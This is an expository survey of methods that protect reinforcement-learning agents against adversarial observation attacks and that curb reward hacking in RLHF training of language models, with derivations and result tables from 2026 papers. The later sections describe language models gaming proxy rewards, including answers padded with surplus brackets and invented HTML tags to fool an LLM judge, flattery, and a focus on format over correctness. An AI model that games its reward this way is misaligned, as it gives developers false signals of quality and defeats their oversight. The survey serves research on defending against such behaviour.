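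A proof of robustness would not depend on which attack is tested. In the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified that no allowed change to any frame would alter their agent's action, which guarantees its perfect score. In RoadRunner they could certify only 47.5 per cent of the actions, and they consider it infeasible to guarantee a return for most tasks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) attempts to provide such guarantees.

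### A common bound for three methods

Two other penalties for protecting agents against altered observations were well known by 2026. Radial, which Oikarinen and co-authors proposed in 2021, minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack. WocaR-RL, which Liang and co-authors proposed in 2022, favours actions whose value stays high under attack. Both worked better when combined with the 2020 smoothness penalty, and Andam and colleagues set out to explain why.

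Let π̃ be the policy that the agent in effect follows under the worst attack, and let J be the expected return. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the unattacked policy's average in state s. The return lost to the attack is exactly

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\tilde\pi,\;a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

The average runs over the states that the attacked agent visits, but ordinary training collects data only from the unattacked one. Using the available states instead requires a correction:

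$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_s,\tilde\pi_s)\big].$$

The first term is Radial's objective, apart from PPO's usual clipping, and the second is the smoothness penalty, which becomes a KL penalty in training. On its own, Radial's objective accounts only for the harm of bad actions in familiar states, so the KL penalty is added to cover the further harm when those actions lead the agent to unfamiliar ones.

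This bound depends on the rewards, so it is zero when all actions are equally good. However, it can be looser than the smoothness bound alone. For the robot on the ledge, it is 3.8, compared with 0.2 for the smoothness bound.

The bound for WocaR-RL explains less. It is twice the smoothness bound minus a term for the average advantage of the agent's normal actions, measured by their values under attack. By the same exact formula, that term equals the lost return, so adding it to both sides and dividing by two gives the smoothness bound again. A separate result on how much the worst-case return improves between updates is a better argument for the combination, and it also includes the KL term.

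### Learning the weight of the penalty

Andam and colleagues then treat robustness as a constraint. The agent maximises its return while an upper bound C(π) on the lost return has to stay below a tolerance Δ, which leads to the problem

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-\Delta\big).$$

If the Lagrange multiplier λ is fixed, λΔ is a constant and what remains is the usual penalised objective, so the earlier methods are the special case of a fixed multiplier. The new methods instead adjust λ after each batch of experience:

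$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\big),$$

where ν is a learning rate. The tolerance is a fraction η of the current return. With a return of 500 and η = 0.2, the agent may lose 100. If C is 140 and ν = 0.001, λ rises by 0.04, and if C is 80, it falls by 0.02. RaC-SA uses the smoothness bound for C and RaC-Radial the Radial bound. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case return doesn't fall between updates.

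Because the bounds are so loose, the constraint may be almost impossible to meet. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of similar size, RaC-SA meets a tolerance of 20 per cent only if the average TV distance is at most 0.001. Otherwise λ rises to its cap and stays there, which amounts to using a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues chose this cap by searching over values from 0.05 to 1, so learning λ doesn't remove the need for tuning. They also rescale the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of the return, which could account for part of any improvement over a fixed weight.

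### Results against learned attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three simulated robots. They trained every agent for 2 million steps and ran each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers, while earlier studies had used at most a few hundred. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
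|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + smoothness | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + smoothness | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
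| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the worst-case return in all six comparisons, often by thousands. The evidence for learning the penalty's weight, as the constrained methods do, is weaker. A constrained method had the best worst-case result on each robot, but it was not always the same method, and each constrained method did worse than its fixed-weight counterpart on one of the three robots.

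The tolerance didn't reliably limit the drop in return. RaC-Radial lost 43 per cent of its return on Hopper with a tolerance of 20 per cent, and RaC-SA lost 33 per cent on Walker2d with a tolerance of 10 per cent. Tightening the tolerance could also make an agent perform worse. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned a return of 4,680 with a tolerance of 20 per cent but 888 with a tolerance of 10 per cent. For each method, Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best under attack, so all the scores are somewhat inflated, and small differences between them mean little.

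### When the right action changes abruptly

The three-state example shows that a smoother policy can earn less. A policy that ignores its observations has no smoothness penalty, but it earns 50, while a policy that responds to them could earn 100.

When actions are continuous, smoothness can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. Suppose a drone has to choose one heading to get past a tree, and should pass on whichever side it is closer to. If the heading changes continuously with position, there must be a position from which the drone flies straight into the tree. A policy that switches abruptly avoids this, and a small error in the observed position near the switch only sends the drone past the other side. But the penalty for the switch is large. If the heading jumps from −1 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the KL divergence is 8 at every position close enough for the adversary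 to trigger the jump. Reducing the adversary's radius reduces the number of such positions but not the penalty at each one.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks like these simulated robots because they expected smooth policies to do well there, so the tasks may suit these methods. Even so, all three constrained methods scored lower than their fixed-weight counterparts on Hopper without an attack. In the video game Freeway, one version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30, though it raised the score under attack from 0 to 30.

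Introducing the penalty gradually can make learning easier. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains agents on clean observations first, because a smoothness penalty at the start can outweigh the task objective. For the fixed-weight methods, Andam and colleagues similarly increased the radius from zero over the first three-quarters of training. However, a strong final penalty still favours a smooth policy where an abrupt one would be better.

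## Penalties against reward hacking in language-model training

Developers train language models on a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model can score well by exploiting the stand-in's mistakes. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In several experiments with small models, a penalty on the length of the gradient worked better, although the theory behind it covers only one kind of mistake. Other methods change the reward so that answers with unreliable scores have less influence on training.

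### Learned, rule-based and judged rewards

In most reinforcement learning of language models, an episode has a single step, in which the state s is a prompt and the action a is a complete answer. The policy's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens. Developers can't compute the true reward r*(s, a), so they use one of three kinds of proxy r(s, a).

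In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r*(a) − r*(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the reward for a is 2 higher than the reward for b, people prefer a 88 per cent of the time. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). For mathematics, developers can instead use a rule that compares the final answer with the known solution, often with extra points for the right format. They can also use another language model as a judge, which reads the answer and scores it.

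In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and some versions then rescale this difference. Each update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured reward hacking with a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, its score from the proxy reward model used in training kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and needlessly long answers among the typical results of reward hacking.

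The standard defence subtracts a KL penalty of strength τ:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\|\pi_{0,s}),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\tau},$$

where π₀ is the starting model and the formula on the right gives the best policy. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the proxy scores it at 10 and everything else at 0. At τ = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer 2 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5, it does so 99.8 per cent of the time. A modest change in the penalty can therefore decide whether hacking takes over.

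### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer training towards policies for which the proxy is accurate, however far these are from the starting model. If J(w) is the expected proxy reward with weights w, they maximise

$$J(w)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla J(w)\|^2.$$

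They estimate the penalty's gradient with the finite-difference method described for SAM. With their settings for mathematics, their pseudocode uses only the gradient computed after the trial step, as SAM does, though the length of that step isn't fixed. Apart from limits on gradient size, those experiments therefore test a form of SAM with rule-based and judged rewards.

The argument for the penalty has three steps, the first of which is that the penalty favours flat maxima. By the mean value theorem, the difference in J between two nearby sets of weights is at most the distance between them times the length of the gradient at some point between them. If the gradient stays short, J changes slowly.

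The second step is that, at a flat maximum, similar answers usually get similar proxy rewards. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the policy draws its answers from a normal distribution around a mean answer, with noise Z of fixed covariance. They call a maximum flat if no weight change up to a given size lowers the expected proxy reward by more than c. Following Lee and Yoon's proof, they infer that shifting the mean answer by up to some distance D also costs at most c. If the slope of the proxy changes by at most B per unit of distance, its slope at the mean answer is at most

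$$G=\frac cD+\frac{BD}{2}+B\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

Call two answers a sharp pair if they lie within δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Near the mean answer the slope is too gentle for sharp pairs to exist, so at least one of the two answers has to lie further out. This gives

$$P(\text{sharp pair})\le 2\,P\Big(\|Z\|>\frac1B\Big(\frac K\delta-G\Big)\Big).$$

For example, let answers be points on a line, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, B = 40 and D = 0.1. A pair counts as sharp if the answers are within 0.1 of each other and their proxy rewards differ by more than 2. At most 0.3 per cent of pairs are sharp when c = 0.2, rising to at most 18 per cent at a less flat maximum with c = 0.8.

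The third step links sharp pairs to errors in the proxy. Suppose the true reward changes by at most M per unit of distance, and Mδ is less than K. Then

$$\mathcal L_{BT}(r)-\mathcal L_{BT}(r^*)\ge 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(M\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where the left side is the extra Bradley–Terry loss from using the proxy in place of the true reward. With M = 5 in the example, the true rewards of a sharp pair differ by at most 0.5, so people prefer the better answer at most 62 per cent of the time. The proxy predicts a preference of at least 88 per cent for one of the answers. Each sharp pair therefore adds at least 2 × 0.26² ≈ 0.13 to the loss.

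The three steps limit the number of sharp pairs and show that such pairs cause error, but they don't limit other kinds of error, so the proxy could still be inaccurate at a flat maximum. If a judge gave full marks to every answer with a confident tone, the proxy would be flat across confident answers and wrong about many of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could then encourage reward hacking, and that a small gradient would give false reassurance. They didn't see this happen in their experiments.

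Like Lee and Yoon's formula, the second step gives a maximum for D where the argument needs a minimum. Ackermann and colleagues also assume that weight changes can move the mean answer in every direction. This guarantees some tolerance for any one prompt, but the amount depends on the direction in which the weights have the least effect, whereas the formula uses the direction in which they have the most.

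A language model's answers are strings of tokens, so they don't follow a normal distribution, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representation, which should place answers with similar meanings close together. Even then, the assumption that the true reward is smooth fits mathematics poorly, because one wrong digit can make a correct answer worthless.

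### Results with reward models

Ackermann and colleagues first studied reference resets, a method from Liu and co-authors (2025) that periodically replaces the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy. Each round multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of e^(r/τ), so k rounds should have the same effect as one round with a penalty k times weaker. In practice, no fixed penalty strength did as well as resets on a task of summarising Reddit posts. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. They also helped two of the three other models and made almost no difference to the third.

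In one of these runs, the gradient grew after each reset and shrank once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the maximum and the Bradley–Terry loss fell as the gradient shrank. This fits the theory, but all three could also have fallen because the policy was converging.

The main test of the gradient penalty used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the better answer in each pair to create the reward model's training data. It also judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent.

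| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The 1.5B column matches one of three complete runs, each with its own starting model and reward model. Across all three, the gradient penalty averaged 32.6 per cent, resets 30.6 and the ordinary KL penalty 30.4. The results varied far more between runs than between methods. In the run with the most accurate reward model, resets scored 42.4 per cent and the gradient penalty 40.2. This makes sense if the gradient penalty helps mainly by avoiding the reward model's mistakes.

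Resets may also be better for summaries. In single-run tests of design choices with Pythia 1B, the gradient penalty scored at most 58.4 per cent, below both results reported above for that model, though the length of training may have differed. At the same penalty strength, the score fell to 49.1 per cent when the trial step changed all the weights instead of only those in the transformer blocks.

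The penalty adds little to the total computing time, most of which is spent generating answers. In one experiment, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### Results with rules and judges

For mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The judge, the 1.5B model, was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The 0.5B model's results after training are averages of three runs.

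| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw hacked answers with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores even though the judge was given the solution. In the 0.5B run they plotted, the gradient grew as the hacking began. A stronger judge also helped. For the smaller model, training with the gradient penalty and the 1.5B judge took about as long and gave about the same accuracy as training with a 4B judge and no penalty.

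They carried the strengths of both penalties over from the earlier experiments, so a better-tuned KL penalty might close some of the gap.

The gain with the rule-based reward has a different explanation, because a wrong number can't pass the rule's check. The reward gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness. Models trained without a penalty perfected the format, while those trained with the gradient penalty followed it slightly less well and solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues count this focus on format as reward hacking, though one could equally blame the designers' choice of points.

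They make a similar claim about MATH, a harder set of problems, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent. Between steps 250 and 1,000, training without the penalty improved accuracy only on the easiest of five difficulty groups, from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent. On the hardest group, accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent without the penalty and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent with it. But without the penalty, accuracy also fell on the second-easiest group, from 76.2 to 73.9 per cent, so a general decline may describe the results better than a focus on easy problems.

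### The dispute over the KL penalty

In these experiments, the KL penalty beat training without a penalty whenever the proxy was a reward model or a judge, but did no better when the proxy was a rule. This is expected if the penalty is a hedge against wrong rewards, as the earlier section on entropy and KL penalties describes, because a hedge has a drawback and helps only when the reward is wrong. Developers have split on whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

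Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bound that partly supports the hedging view. Let h(a) be the absolute error of the proxy on answer a. For every κ > 0,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[h(a)]\le\frac1\kappa\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\kappa h(a)}\big]\Big].$$

A small KL divergence therefore limits the average error under the trained policy. The last term depends on unmeasured errors, including rare ones, because the exponential weights large errors heavily.

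The total KL divergence also gives little information about which answers have become more common. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, several methods reached their best gold scores at a KL divergence of about 32. At that distance, the penalty would be the same for a policy that gives only answers the starting model would produce once in 79 trillion attempts and for one that has changed its wording slightly throughout, by 0.16 per token over 200 tokens, without any loss of quality.

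Wang and colleagues argue that staying close to the starting model limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy, and can block real improvements. They use the KL divergence only to estimate how unreliable the proxy has become.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that a suitable reward model makes the penalty unnecessary. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 sampled answers. They then adjust it to lower the scores of the chosen answers relative to those of a reference policy. The adjusted model must still predict the human comparisons well, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

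They tested this on summarisation with Pythia 1B, using PPO to train the policy and a larger language model to judge its summaries against human-written ones. The table gives the win rate in per cent, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

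Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained with the pessimistic model. A policy can therefore move very far from its starting point and still write good summaries. But the best result without the penalty was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with it, so on this task the pessimistic reward model was a substitute for the penalty but not clearly an improvement on it. The gain was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the score rose from 91.8 to 98.3 per cent.

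The theory of Xu and colleagues covers only policies that pick the best of several samples. Choosing among 64 samples can make an answer at most 64 times as likely, which limits the KL divergence from the sampling model to ln 64 ≈ 4.2. The PPO policy has a divergence of 114, far outside the range in which they trained the reward model to be pessimistic. The policy still performed well, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

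### Discounting uncertain rewards

A reward model normally gives one number per answer, with no indication of how reliable it is. Hahami and colleagues replace this number with a probability distribution p over possible rewards, which might come from an ensemble of reward models trained separately. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays τ times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward of an answer is then

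$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let Q* be proportional to p(r)e^(−r/τ), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\tau\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and its minimum is zero, at Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore −τ ln E_p[e^(−r/τ)]. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, this is exactly

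$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{v}{2\tau}.$$

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the starting model gives two answers equally often. Answer A has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The discount is 1.0 for A and 0.16 for B, which leaves effective rewards of 1.0 and 1.34. The discount lowers the probability that the best KL-penalised policy gives answer A from 73 per cent to 34 per cent.

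Coste and co-authors had already tried several ways of combining an ensemble's scores, and Hahami and colleagues show that these are special cases of the effective reward. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean score as τ grows without limit and its lowest score as τ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The variance formula can be very inaccurate for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. At τ = 1, the exact effective reward is 0.43, while the variance formula gives 0.68. At τ = 0.2, the exact value is −0.68, but the formula gives −2.2, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

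The discount may still need separate tuning, even though the formula sets it using τ, the strength of the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for both only for simplicity, and they note that the two have different roles. They also derive a bonus of v/2τ for uncertainty when they start from a Bayesian argument instead of an adversary, so the mathematics alone doesn't require caution. A small ensemble also measures the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five members. If every member makes the same mistake, the variance is zero and there is no discount. Their paper gives a derivation but no training results.

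### Robust regret

Pessimism about rewards can also be excessive. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an adversary that may choose any distribution of reward functions within a set Wasserstein distance of the learned one. The expected reward depends only on each answer's mean reward, so for each prompt the adversary can in effect change the list of rewards by a total of δ. By the dual-norm identity, the worst-case reward of a policy π is

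$$\sum_i\pi_ir_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

The penalty depends only on the probability of the most likely answer. If two answers have proxy rewards of 1 and 0.2, and δ = 1, the best policy chooses each with equal probability, even though the first has a much higher proxy reward.

Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead, which is how much more the policy could have earned by always giving the answer that turns out to be best. The adversary hurts the policy most by raising the reward of an answer that it rarely gives. The worst-case regret is

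$$\delta+\max_i(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_ir_i.$$

In the example, the best policy gives the first answer 90 per cent of the time. If the proxy is right, this policy scores 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the even split.

Minimising regret provably earns at least as much true reward as maximising the worst-case reward whenever the proxy ranks the answers correctly. That condition excludes the most serious reward hacking, in which the proxy ranks a bad answer first. If the ranking were known to be correct, always giving the top answer would be better than either method.

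A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical algorithm uses a sampled group. It adds a bonus to answers with a high proxy reward but a low probability, and increases δ as the KL divergence from the starting model grows. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with five runs per method and no KL penalty. They measured the highest improvement in the score from a separate gold reward model.

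| Method | Highest gold improvement |
|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a variance discount | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The variance discount did slightly better than the plain ensemble mean, but both did worse than ordinary training with one reward model. Robust regret didn't eliminate hacking either, since the gold score peaked when the proxy score had improved by 2.53. Developers would need to know when to stop training to benefit from that peak. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the algorithm, which isn't possible for developers who are already using their best reward model.

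A very strong KL penalty keeps the policy at the starting model, which at least writes sensible text. In the theory of robust regret, a very large δ instead spreads the policy's probability evenly over all possible answers, most of which are nonsense.

### Updates that could have the wrong sign

In GRPO, a reward error does the most harm when it reverses the sign of an answer's advantage, because the update then goes in the wrong direction. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily this could happen. A typical reward model computes a list of features h for each answer and multiplies them by a final layer of weights u. The advantage of answer j is u·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. If an adversary changes u by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the dual-norm identity limits the change in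 the advantage to ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can bring the advantage A_j to zero is therefore

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues replace each advantage with its worst case, A_j(1 − ε/Δ_j). Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Δ is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. At ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5, so the method makes the second answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. They keep such reversals, and set ε in each batch so that Δ falls below ε for a chosen fraction of the answers.

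The worst case is exact for changes to the final layer but doesn't cover errors in the features, such as failing to distinguish a sound argument from one that only looks sound. Including the other layers would require a separate gradient of the reward model for every answer, which Ono and colleagues found too computationally demanding for larger models.

The method needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data, so developers can use it with a reward model that someone else trained. Ono and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In most settings, it had a higher win rate under the gold reward model than ordinary GRPO, an ensemble with a variance discount and two other methods for preventing reward hacking.
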